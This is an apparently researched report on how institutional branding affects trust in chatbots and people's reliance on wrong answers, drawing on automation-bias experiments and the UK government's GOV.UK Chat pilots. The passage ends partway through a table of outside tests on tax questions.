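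The advice's credibility depended about as much on whether it sounded right as on who gave it. Some participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as seeking emergency care for chest discomfort. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 3.46 for credibility, and the surprising advice scored 3.12. This gap was more than twice as large in the chest-pain conversation (0.48) as in the one about cholesterol (0.20).

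The source also mattered less when participants judged whether the patient should take the advice. The human nurse's advantage over the AI nurse was 5% of the scale on that question, compared with 10% for credibility. Expected advice had an advantage of about 9% on both questions. A name that raises trust ratings may therefore not raise reliance by as much. A wrong answer that sounds like common sense might also be more persuasive than a correct one that doesn't, regardless of whose name is on it. The experiment couldn't test this, because all of the advice was meant to be accurate.

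Participants who were more sceptical of medicine tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but their ratings of ChatGPT's competence hardly varied with scepticism. The researchers measured scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Landrum and colleagues think the AI nurse appealed to sceptics because it seemed to have medical expertise without belonging to the medical establishment. If so, adding a hospital's name to a chatbot could reduce this group's trust in it, though the correlation is weak and the analysis was exploratory.

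### A county government or a telephone company

In an experiment with 11,290 people in and around Nairobi, Chen and colleagues varied only the named provider of the county portal, which is the right way to isolate the effect of a name. But the portal was mainly for paying county fees and parking charges, so participants didn't have to judge whether an answer was true.

People who read only Safaricom's name were 0.05 points more willing to use the portal, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who read only the county's. They were also more likely to click for more information, by 5 percentage points from a base of 61%. Clicking is a small act, but it is something people did, not just something they said they would do. Naming both providers raised willingness by only 0.01 points and clicks by 2 percentage points, and neither increase was distinguishable from zero. Adding the county's name therefore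 seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of Safaricom's.

These results may understate how much an institution's name affects trust. All three descriptions said the portal was available through the app for M-Pesa, Safaricom's payment service, so even people in the county group could guess that the company was involved. The contrast between state and business was also less clear because the Kenyan government was one of Safaricom's two largest shareholders.

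The effect of a name depended on whether people already trusted it. Among those who trusted Safaricom but not their county, naming Safaricom alone raised willingness by 0.11 points. Among the 287 people who trusted their county but not Safaricom, it lowered willingness by 0.22. (The paper's appendix appears to list these figures under trust in government, but the averages match the question about willingness.) The second group is small and the researchers had not predicted this result, so it may not hold up. Still, it is consistent with trust transfer, in which a name attracts people who trust it and puts off those who don't.

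Chen and colleagues had set out to test whether trust transfers in the other direction, from the company to the government, and found that it didn't. They suggest that people's views of their government were too settled for a partner's name to change, and that residents had no obvious way to punish Safaricom if the county let them down. Most people have no settled opinion of a new chatbot, so the first reason wouldn't apply to one. Trust might pass more easily from a government to its chatbot than from a company to a government, but the Kenyan data can't confirm this.

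The sample also limits conclusions about people who distrust the state. More than 90% of participants were under 35, 43% were students, and 76% trusted the national government at least somewhat, a far higher share than in other Kenyan surveys.

### Does trust in government carry over to its chatbot?

Researchers have also asked people how much they trust the government and compared their answers with their views of its chatbot. The results from China and Estonia were opposite.

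In the Chinese experiment with officials and chatbots, the 318 participants imagined asking a government website for an office's opening hours. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* reports that those who trusted the government more also trusted the service more, with a standardised coefficient of 0.36. They also saw less risk in the service, which was associated with trusting it more. Both relationships were stronger when a human official replied than when a chatbot did, so trust in the government seems to have only partly carried over to the chatbot.

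The pattern also depended on perceived risk. When people saw little risk, those with high trust in the government trusted the chatbot's service more than the official's, and those with low trust in the government trusted the official's more. When people saw a lot of risk, it made no difference who replied. These comparisons need repeating, because the sample was fairly small and split into many groups, and 90% of participants had a university degree.

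The experiment could have given stronger evidence that trust in government causes trust in its chatbot. Before the task, half of the participants read a positive news report about public services and half read a negative one. But the main analysis relates people's trust in the service to their own ratings of the government instead of comparing the two groups. Even comparing the two groups would have been an imperfect test, because the negative report mentioned citizens receiving inaccurate information, which is a reason to doubt the service itself. Also, one of the two questions used to measure risk asked whether government services in general are safe and reliable, so people who trust the government would score low on risk almost by definition.

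In Estonia, by contrast, Alishani and Homburg (2025), in *When citizens meet the chatbot*, found that trust in government did not predict whether people intended to use a government chatbot. They showed 1,058 residents two short stories in which a "virtual assistant" helped someone, first to renew a passport and then to find medical care and book an appointment. They varied how much information the assistant asked for and whether it explained its decisions. Neither made a detectable difference to intended use, which averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7.

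After allowing for the other factors, each extra point of trust in government was associated with only 0.03 points more intended use of the passport assistant and 0.04 points more of the medical one. Someone at the top of the seven-point trust scale would therefore score about 0.2 points higher on intended use of the passport assistant than someone at the bottom. Perceived usefulness mattered most for the passport assistant (0.75 points per point), and trust in the technology mattered most for the medical one (0.63).

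This is weaker evidence against borrowed authority than it seems, because Alishani and Homburg held trust in technology constant, by which they mean the belief that a chatbot is helpful and reliable. If a government's name works by making its chatbot seem reliable, holding that belief constant removes the effect being tested. The analysis shows that trust in government adds almost nothing among people who find the chatbot equally useful and reliable, but not whether trust in government led them to find it useful and reliable in the first place. In the passport analysis, trust in government shared about a fifth of its variation with the other factors, so it could have had some effect through them.

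The assistants in both stories also belonged to the government. The experiment had no commercial version to compare them with, so it doesn't show whether the government's name raised or lowered people's willingness to use them.

Leaving usefulness and reliability out of the analysis would not solve the problem, because trust in an institution and trust in its chatbot can be correlated for other reasons. Some people trust most things. Others may trust the government because its online services have worked well for them. In the German survey, among people who used both chatbots, trust in the university had a correlation of 0.38 with trust in the university's chatbot and 0.27 with trust in ChatGPT, which the university neither made nor endorsed. The first correlation alone therefore doesn't show that trust passed from the university to its chatbot.

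Researchers can't detect this general tendency to trust if they ask people only about the institution's own chatbot. If they also asked the same people about a commercial chatbot, they could roughly subtract the tendency and estimate how much trust comes from the institution's name.

### The five studies compared

| Study | Design | What varied | Outcome | Direction for the institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
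| Chen and colleagues, Kenya | Random assignment, 11,290 people | Provider named for a payments portal: county, Safaricom or both | Willingness to use it; clicks for information | Slightly lower under the county's name than under Safaricom's |
| Landrum and colleagues, US | Random assignment, 1,502 people | Human nurse, "AI nurse" or ChatGPT | Credibility of advice; whether to take it | No gain from a medical label; no hospital named |
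| Hannig and colleagues, Germany | Survey, 116 people who used both chatbots | University's chatbot or ChatGPT, with several differences besides the name | Trust; perceived hallucinations | Higher trust, fewer perceived hallucinations |
| Hannig and colleagues, Germany | Survey, 287 people who used one chatbot | As above | Trust; perceived hallucinations | No difference in trust; somewhat fewer perceived hallucinations |
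| *Trusting Humans or Bots?*, China | Random assignment, 318 people | Official or chatbot; good or bad news about government | Trust in the service | Higher with trust in government, which is a correlation |
| Alishani and Homburg, Estonia | Random assignment, 1,058 people | Information requested; explanation given | Intended use | No clear link with trust in government, after allowing for usefulness and trust in technology |

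## Do people follow wrong answers from an official chatbot?

None of these studies recorded whether people acted on a wrong answer. Most experiments that deliberately include wrong answers keep the source's name the same, so they show how readily people follow a machine's mistakes but not how an official name affects this. The experiment with Indian health workers varied both the source's name and the accuracy of the answers.

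### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can cause errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used a simple flight simulator in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Eighty students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching some gauges and a map. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong and told them the gauges and map were always accurate.

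Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all of them.

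The aid was still useful overall. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the scores on the other 88 events, which the aid handled properly. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 83.0 of these, and students without it to 71.9. On the 12 events that the aid got wrong, the averages were 5.6 and 11.8. The aid therefore led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events and about 6 fewer on the 12. On these figures, it would do more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the 88.

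These students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. Pilots also relied on automation more than they said they would. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire message. The same pilots later said on a questionnaire that such a message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. A survey that asks people whether they would check a chatbot's answer could similarly understate how much they rely on it.

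A user who pays the wrong fee because an official chatbot stated it makes an error of commission, while a claimant who never looks for a condition the chatbot left out makes an error of omission. Checking a chatbot's answer takes more effort than glancing at a gauge, since the user has to find and read another page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

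The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Patients and benefit claimants fall somewhere between these groups, because they care about the answer but often know little about the subject.

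In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Although the cadets seemed better at resisting bad advice, they were no more willing to take good advice.

### Doctors and officials

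The evidence is mixed on whether medical training protects people from a chatbot's medical errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

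Doctors with the error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from about 8 to 20. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably around 28 points, assuming scores on the others didn't change. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

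The trial had no group of doctors working without AI, so part of the difference may have arisen because good advice on all six cases helped the comparison group, rather than because the errors misled anyone. A chatbot that is wrong in half of all cases would also be very bad, and doctors who met errors that often in practice might learn to distrust it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A hospital's name might give a chatbot credibility before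 its first mistake, as the ten correct suggestions were meant to do for the AI product.

Primary care doctors were more resistant to wrong advice in an experiment by Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, describes how nearly 800 people used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the tool gave a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, but doctors also deferred more if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view.

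This effect of order could explain some of the disagreement between the studies. It also matters for public chatbots because someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually has no answer of their own to compare with the chatbot's, whereas a doctor can make a diagnosis first and then compare it with the machine's.

Officials who use AI to decide other people's cases could also pass its mistakes on to the public. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In three Dutch experiments, the last with civil servants, participants received a prediction from one or the other, along with information that gave them reason to doubt it. They followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert, so the experiments found no automation bias, meaning extra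 deference to a machine. Participants may still have followed bad advice, but replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not have made them more critical.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, in which decision-makers follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. They found it among citizens, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but not among civil servants. They think the civil servants avoided it because they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and were unusually alert to the danger.

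### Readers who can't tell a bad answer from a good one

Wrong medical answers seem to persuade lay readers about as well as doctors' answers do. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three experiments by Shekar and colleagues, each with 100 online participants. The researchers took patients' questions and doctors' replies from a health forum and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four doctors then judged the AI's answers, and the researchers used those judgments to sort the answers into high and low accuracy.

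Participants couldn't reliably distinguish the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as the most valid, trustworthy and complete, and rated the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors' replies. They also reported a strong tendency to follow the potentially harmful advice in the inaccurate answers and to seek unnecessary medical attention. However, these were stated intentions about someone else's question. The doctors had also written their replies as volunteers on a forum, possibly in a hurry. The AI answers came from GPT-3, which is long out of date. Newer models make fewer medical errors, but the remaining errors are at least as well written, so there is little reason to think readers can spot them more easily.

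In one of the three experiments, the researchers told participants at random that an answer came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by an AI. Participants trusted the accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. A hospital's name might have a similar effect, but the doctor label credited the answer to a person, whereas users of a hospital's chatbot can still see that it is a chatbot.

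Xu and colleagues measured the effect on lay people's accuracy more directly. When the AI tool was right, its explanations raised their diagnostic accuracy by about 13%. When it was wrong, they lowered it by about 21%. Treating both figures as percentage points, the tool improves lay accuracy on average only if its own accuracy p satisfies

13p > 21(1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 62%. Most current chatbots would pass that test on common questions. But the calculation counts every error equally, and mistaking a melanoma for a harmless mole is far worse than the reverse.

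Xu suggests that experts judge an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices can treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence. An institution's name could matter most to novices, who have few other reasons to accept or doubt the answer. However, neither of these experiments with lay readers used an institution's name.

### Four chatbots for Indian health workers

The workers in the experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues were women from Rajasthan, in northern India, whom the health system recruits from their own communities to support mothers and young children. They had an average of almost 15 years' experience, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model. The researchers showed them screenshots of WhatsApp conversations with four chatbots:

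- A neutral chatbot, with a picture of a robot, gave only the information.
- A peer-statistics chatbot described what most health workers in the area did, for example that 84% of them gave a vaccine at birth.
- A peer-story chatbot described what one fellow worker had done.
- A health-department chatbot displayed the department's emblem and cited its guidelines in formal language.

Each worker judged four conversations. Two were about routine matters that the official protocols answer clearly, such as when to vaccinate a baby. The other two were about situations where the protocol was hard to carry out. In one, a mother wanted to give birth in a health facility but her family objected. The correct advice was to keep counselling the family, and the incorrect advice was to stop.

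The table gives the share of right and wrong answers that workers said they would follow. The counts in brackets are those that fit the published percentages.

| Chatbot | Routine: right answers followed | Routine: wrong answers followed | Contested: right answers followed | Contested: wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 81.8% (9 of 11) | 55.6% (10 of 18) | 85.7% (12 of 14) | 53.3% (8 of 15) |
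| Peer statistics | 86.7% (13 of 15) | 57.1% (8 of 14) | 71.4% (10 of 14) | 80.0% (12 of 15) |
| Peer story | 75.0% (9 of 12) | 90.0% (18 of 20) | 93.8% (15 of 16) | 100% (16 of 16) |
| Health department | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 9.1% (1 of 11) | 88.9% (16 of 18) | 7.1% (1 of 14) |

Compared with the neutral chatbot, workers followed slightly more of the department chatbot's right answers and far fewer of its wrong ones, so the official name did not simply make them more trusting. Calibrated trust, the share of right answers followed minus the share of wrong answers followed, was about 81 points for the department's chatbot on routine questions and 26 for the neutral one. It was −15 points for the peer-story chatbot, because workers followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

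The figure of 9.1% is one answer out of 11, so it is very uncertain. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 41%. Combining the routine and contested questions helps. Workers followed 2 of the department chatbot's 25 wrong answers (8%, with a range of about 1% to 26%) and 18 of the neutral chatbot's 33 (55%, with a range of about 36% to 72%). Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, even though the size of the difference is unclear. (The paper gives the same regression results for both kinds of question, but they match only the routine ones, so they don't amount to a second confirmation.)

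Workers liked the department's chatbot least. When they chose between pairs of chatbots, it won 11 of its 61 comparisons, while the peer-story chatbot won 53. One worker complained that it felt as if it was "checking me instead of helping me". Others feared being judged for asking an official source about menstruation or family planning. If a health department offered this chatbot, workers might rarely follow its wrong answers, partly because they would seldom use it.

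### Why did workers reject the department's wrong answers?

Wadhwa and colleagues think the formal voice made workers stop and check. One participant said she already knew the answer to a routine question, but the official style made her slow down and compare, which was how she noticed the mistake. On contested questions, the formal language reminded another participant of her training. The peer-story chatbot seemed to have the opposite effect. When it confirmed something one worker did every day, she said yes without stopping to think.

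The content of the wrong answers suggests another explanation. When the department's chatbot was wrong about the family that objected, it claimed that workers should not insist under the department's guidelines. The workers had been trained on those guidelines, so they could recognise the claim as false. The peer-story chatbot claimed that a fellow worker had stopped counselling the family, which was plausible and impossible for the participant to check. Whatever effect the tone had, naming the department may therefore have helped because it turned the advice into a claim about rules the workers knew.

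The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or whether the emblem itself made the difference, because the department's chatbot always combined the emblem, the formal tone and the reference to guidelines. If the tone or the guidelines provided the protection, a hospital that adds only its logo to a warm, conversational chatbot would get none of it. Testing the emblem with and without each of the other two features would help to settle this.

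The set-up may also have exaggerated the difference. There were only five questions of each kind, and the researchers didn't balance them perfectly across the chatbots, so some chatbots may have had errors that were easier to spot. Each conversation was a static picture of one question and answer. In daily use, workers might get used to the official voice and stop slowing down for it, as Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge. A researcher also sat with each worker and asked her to explain her decisions, which probably encouraged more thought than a busy day in the field would.

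### Would it work for patients?

Most patients can't do what these health workers did. Slowing down helps someone who already knows the vaccination schedule, but a parent who doesn't can reread a wrong answer without finding the error. The official voice could still help if it prompted the parent to call a nurse or look up the schedule, but it could also persuade the parent that there was no need to check.

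The interviews offer some reason to expect the latter. One worker read in the peer-story chatbot's answer that a measles-rubella vaccine missed at nine months shouldn't be given later. This was new to her and confused her, but she accepted it because a fellow worker had supposedly given the same advice, and she thought it might be a new rule that her training hadn't covered. A patient could just as easily take an unfamiliar claim from a hospital's chatbot for the latest medical advice. Less experienced workers were also somewhat more receptive to the department's chatbot. One who was new to the job and knew few colleagues said she found it easier to go by the department's guidelines. These differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that people who know less may rely more on the institution.

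The results for lay people in the skin-diagnosis experiment are another reason not to assume that patients would catch errors as the health workers did. I expect an official name to reduce overreliance mainly among people who know the institution's rules, such as its own staff, and to either not affect it or increase it among people who don't. No experiment has yet given patients right and wrong answers with and without a hospital's name, so this is a guess.

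Wadhwa and colleagues recommend that a chatbot use peer stories while someone is exploring a subject and switch to an official voice, with a citation, for questions about doses or referrals. They also suggest combining the two by saying that a named colleague did something and that the department's guidelines recommend it. They didn't test either idea. A wrong answer backed by both a story and an official reference could be more persuasive than one backed by either alone, at least to someone who doesn't know the guidelines.

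### Chatbots on British government pages

In November 2023, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, and the innovation charity Nesta ran a much larger trial of chatbots with the general public. They asked about 5,000 UK adults to find information on government web pages. One task was about a landlord who wanted to raise the rent by 35% during a fixed-term tenancy, and the other was about a constipated child. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions about each, and all the answers were on the page.

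In BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), researchers randomly assigned 1,090 people to government web pages alone and the rest to the same pages with one of four chatbots. The first was a basic chatbot in the corner of the page, and the second was similar but had a cartoon character. The third filled the top of the page, and the fourth was the same size but opened with a message about how it worked and the limitations of AI advice. All four used an OpenAI model instructed to answer from the relevant government page.

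People with access to a chatbot answered slightly fewer questions correctly than those with only the web page. BIT reviewed the conversations and found that the chatbots' answers weren't inaccurate, so errors don't explain the difference. BIT suggests that the chatbot distracted people from a short, clear page that already contained the answer. If so, an official chatbot can leave people worse informed even when its answers are accurate.

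Only about 40% of those who saw a chatbot sent it a message. They scored higher than those who ignored it, but this doesn't show that the chatbot helped, because, as BIT notes, the people who chose to use it may have been more engaged and so more accurate anyway. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and there the groups shown a chatbot did slightly worse.

People didn't seem to notice that the chatbot wasn't helping. Between 64% and 69% of those with a chatbot said the task wasn't challenging, compared with 62% of those without one, and both groups were about equally confident in their answers. Support for government use of AI on such problems rose from 63% to an average of 75%, even among people who had only used a chatbot that didn't improve their scores and may have lowered them.

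The message about AI's limitations made little difference to attitudes. In BIT's slides, 46% of people without a chatbot agreed that AI is trustworthy, compared with 59% of those who saw the full-width chatbot, with or without the message. BIT's written account gives 56% for people without a chatbot and 63% for all those with one, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. The information was considered trustworthy by 89% of people who saw the message and 90% of those who saw the chatbot without it. These ratings of AI and of mostly correct information don't show whether the message would have stopped anyone from following a wrong answer, because the chatbots didn't give any.

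BIT suggests that people may have trusted the AI more because they saw it on a government website. The trial can't test this because it had no unbranded chatbot to compare with the official ones. Every participant, including those without a chatbot, used pages from GOV.UK or the NHS.

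## What did the British government learn from testing GOV.UK Chat?

In late 2023, while BIT was running its trial, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, was testing a chatbot with the site's users. BIT could only suggest that the government's website had made people more trusting. GDS saw signs of this in its own users and published the finding, even though it suggested that GOV.UK's good reputation was causing a problem.

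### The first experiment

The prototype ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and GDS opened it to more people in five phases. The first three were internal to government, the fourth had a dozen users, and GDS invited 1,000 people to the fifth. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that, of the 157 people whose survey answers were analysed, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But experts who assessed a sample of the responses found them less accurate than GOV.UK requires. GDS also found a few hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

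Some users underestimated or dismissed the risk of error. GDS attributed this to the "credibility and duty of care" that they associated with GOV.UK. The phrase "duty of care" suggests that these users expected the government to protect them from bad answers, presumably by checking the chatbot before letting them use it. GDS was checking it, and was finding that the answers weren't yet good enough.

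This is evidence that such users exist, but GDS didn't say how many there were, and the people who filled in the survey may have been keener than the rest. Everyone used the official version, so GDS inferred the link to the brand from what it saw and heard. Still, it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a finding that made its own project harder to defend. One reader commented under the post that GOV.UK shouldn't use AI chatbots because of this finding. GDS continued the project and tried to correct what users believed.

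### Three mistaken beliefs

By November 2024, the designers had a clearer idea of what users were getting wrong. The Government Digital Service lists three beliefs that some of them held:

- An answer would be inaccurate only if the user had made a mistake in asking the question.
- An answer couldn't be inaccurate, because the information came from GOV.UK.
- If an answer was inaccurate, the user would be able to spot it.

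The belief about badly worded questions is partly true, since most of the hallucinations in the first experiment were replies to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. It becomes dangerous when someone words a question carefully and concludes that the answer must be right. The belief about GOV.UK content is the clearest example of people trusting the chatbot because they trust GOV.UK.

People's confidence that they can spot errors may be the hardest of the three to correct, because an ordinary warning doesn't remove it. Someone can accept that the chatbot makes mistakes and still see no need to check its answers, if they expect mistakes to be obvious. But someone who doesn't know the rule can rarely tell that a threshold is wrong.

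The designers also tested deliberately provocative versions of the chatbot, including some with different logos, to find out which elements mattered to users. They found that users took GOV.UK's crown logo as a sign that the tool was trustworthy. This is the closest GDS came to testing the effect of the emblem alone, but it published no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Redesigning the warnings

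GDS wanted the chatbot to look different from the website without damaging the GOV.UK brand. The designers gave it an avatar, animations, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental". They avoided pictures of robots and magic, which they thought would obscure how the technology works.

It took the designers several attempts to warn users effectively about the chatbot's mistakes. Neither a short text on the start page nor a separate page headed "before you start" worked well enough. The designers then moved the warnings into the conversation, as a series of timed messages shown when someone first used the chatbot. The messages explained what a hallucination is and that the chatbot could present wrong information confidently. The user had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

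They also described hallucination as a limit of all generative AI, so that users wouldn't think it was unique to GOV.UK Chat. This explanation is accurate, and it counters the belief that errors come only from users' own mistakes. It also protects the brand, but a user could accept that generative AI hallucinates and still assume that the government's chatbot doesn't.

GDS put links under each answer to the pages the chatbot had used, with the heading "check this answer". The links were originally a tool for the team, but in testing users followed them when they wanted more detail or reassurance. GDS concluded that the pages were a marker of credibility. This could undermine the links' purpose of helping users check answers, because a link can reassure someone who never opens it. GDS later analysed the paths of 4,764 visits to the chatbot, but its summary of the pilots doesn't include the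 share of users who opened a link.

After these changes, almost 80% of the people in GDS's research knew that the chatbot's answers could be wrong. GDS says this share was much higher than before, but it had also changed how it asked the question, so the new wording may explain some of the increase.

The figure also doesn't show whether people had stopped overestimating the chatbot's accuracy. A user who thinks only one answer in a thousand is wrong would still agree that it can make mistakes. GDS would have to ask users how many answers in 100 they expect to be right, then compare their guesses with its own assessments. It hasn't published such a comparison.

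GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024), published in the same month as the account of the mistaken beliefs, says that "users can trust the answer comes from government" because the chatbot draws on GOV.UK. It also explains the risk of hallucination, but that statement is close to the belief the designers were trying to correct.

### How the chatbot answers a question

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, with checks before and after the model writes its answer. The version in the app works roughly as follows, according to DSIT and the Government Digital Service:

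1. Software searches the question for personal data, such as an email address or a card number, and rejects the question if it finds any.
2. A filter blocks inappropriate questions. The model sorts the others by what the user seems to want, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance could answer. If the question is ambiguous, the chatbot can ask the user to clarify it.
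3. The system searches about 700,000 passages, taken from roughly 100,000 pages, for those closest in meaning to the question.
4. The model writes an answer from these passages and cites the pages. If the guidance covers only part of the question, it gives a partial answer.
5. A language model screens the draft and holds it back if it contains advice or falls short in language, tone or quality.
6. The user receives the answer with links to the pages and a reminder to check it.

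The screening in step 5 covers more than facts, and a clear, polite answer that leaves out a condition could presumably pass it. GDS added the clarifying questions in step 2 because some people in its first public pilot got no answer when they phrased their questions in ways the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence.

According to a 2024 press release, *Government’s experimental AI chatbot to help people set up small businesses*, the chatbot also refuses questions that might lead to an illegal answer, expose sensitive financial information or push it into taking a political position.

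Mistakes are harder to correct in a chatbot than on a web page. An official who finds a wrong fee on a page can change the number. GDS says it can't fix GOV.UK Chat one question at a time, because every change has to work across all government guidance. Correcting a wrong answer may therefore require changing the search or the model's instructions, then testing whether other answers have become worse.

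### From 76% to 90%

The first public pilot began in November 2024, with links on 30 of GOV.UK's business pages. Its 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. In the second pilot, 641 people with a test version of the GOV.UK app asked 2,670 questions over four weeks in 2025. By then GDS had replaced OpenAI's models with Anthropic's Claude.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that assessed accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. GDS credits its data scientists and better models. It doesn't say whether both figures come from the same questions, so easier questions could account for some of the gain.

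Subject experts and automated tools rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The automated tools include a language model that scores each answer on several measures, including factual precision, the share of the answer's claims that are right, and factual recall, the share of the necessary facts that it contains. If a benefit has four conditions and the chatbot states only three, all correctly, its precision is 100% but its recall is 75%, and a claimant who fails the fourth condition would be misled.

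Many of the inaccurate 10% of answers are incomplete in this way, but GDS doesn't publish how many are incomplete and how many contain false statements.

The 90% also needs reading alongside the answer rate. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions that fall within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answers, then out of 100 such questions

100 × 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 79

get an answer that meets the standard, about 9 get one that doesn't, and 12 get none. Getting no answer is usually safer than getting a wrong one, but it still leaves someone without help.

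GDS gives no figures to support its claim that GOV.UK Chat outscores consumer assistants. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British research organisation, also tested general chatbots on questions that citizens ask. It found that they were generally accurate but very inconsistent, and that some answers in the "long tail" were significantly wrong. An average score can hide serious errors, because two chatbots could both score 90% when one leaves out minor details and the other gives made-up deadlines.

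Users' opinions changed much less than the accuracy did. In the survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in the first experiment. These percentages appear to come from only 45 responses, so the true share who found it useful could be from about 59% to 84%. The answers had also become slow, averaging 10.7 seconds, and people may have come to expect more from chatbots since 2023. But opinions might also have changed little because users can't tell how accurate the answers are.

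### Do 1,500 substandard answers mean 1,500 people harmed?

GDS added the chatbot to the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially on 14 May. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had by then asked over 15,000 questions, and that the chatbot was performing as well as in the recent pilot. If 90% of the answers met the standard,

15,000 × 0.10 = 1,500

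answers did not. This assumes that every question got an answer. If the chatbot answered 88% of them, the number is about 1,320.

It would be wrong to conclude that the chatbot harmed 1,500 people. A missing condition does no damage to someone it doesn't apply to. Some users open the linked page and find the correct rule, while others were only curious or ask a helpline before doing anything. The 15,000 questions also came from far fewer people, who asked about two each. A better estimate of the number of answers that mislead someone into acting is

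questions × share below standard × share where the fault matters to that user × share of those users who act without checking

If the fault matters in 40% of the 1,500 faulty answers, and half of the users who receive those answers act without checking, then 1,500 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 300 answers lead someone to act on a mistake. Both percentages are invented for illustration. If the official name persuades more users to skip the check, so that 70% act instead of 50%, the number rises to 420, with 120 of them due to the name.

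GDS has published good evidence on the first two terms and almost none on the others. It had a chance to learn more in the web pilot, when 99 people each attempted five timed tasks with the chatbot, but it didn't report in its summary of the pilots how many tasks left the person with a wrong belief. DSIT says the chatbot was faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK alone and comparable to using the site's search, so search may have served many users just as well.

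The app had 563,000 registered users in launch week, according to Trendall. If they all asked questions at the same rate as the early users, about 108,000 answers would fall below the standard.

### Tests by outsiders

Tax is one of the subjects people ask GOV.UK Chat about most, and outside experts have found its clearest mistakes there. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, asked the chatbot a series of common questions in May 2026 and described the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The consumer organisation Which? also tried the chatbot soon after the launch.

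| Question | What the chatbot answered | Verdict | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone with £5,000 of bank interest need to do a tax return? | The sum is below the £10,000 threshold, but other factors could require a return | Right, and thorough | LITRG |
| Is capital gains tax due on a house given to a sister? | No | Wrong: tax may be due, because a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value | LITRG |
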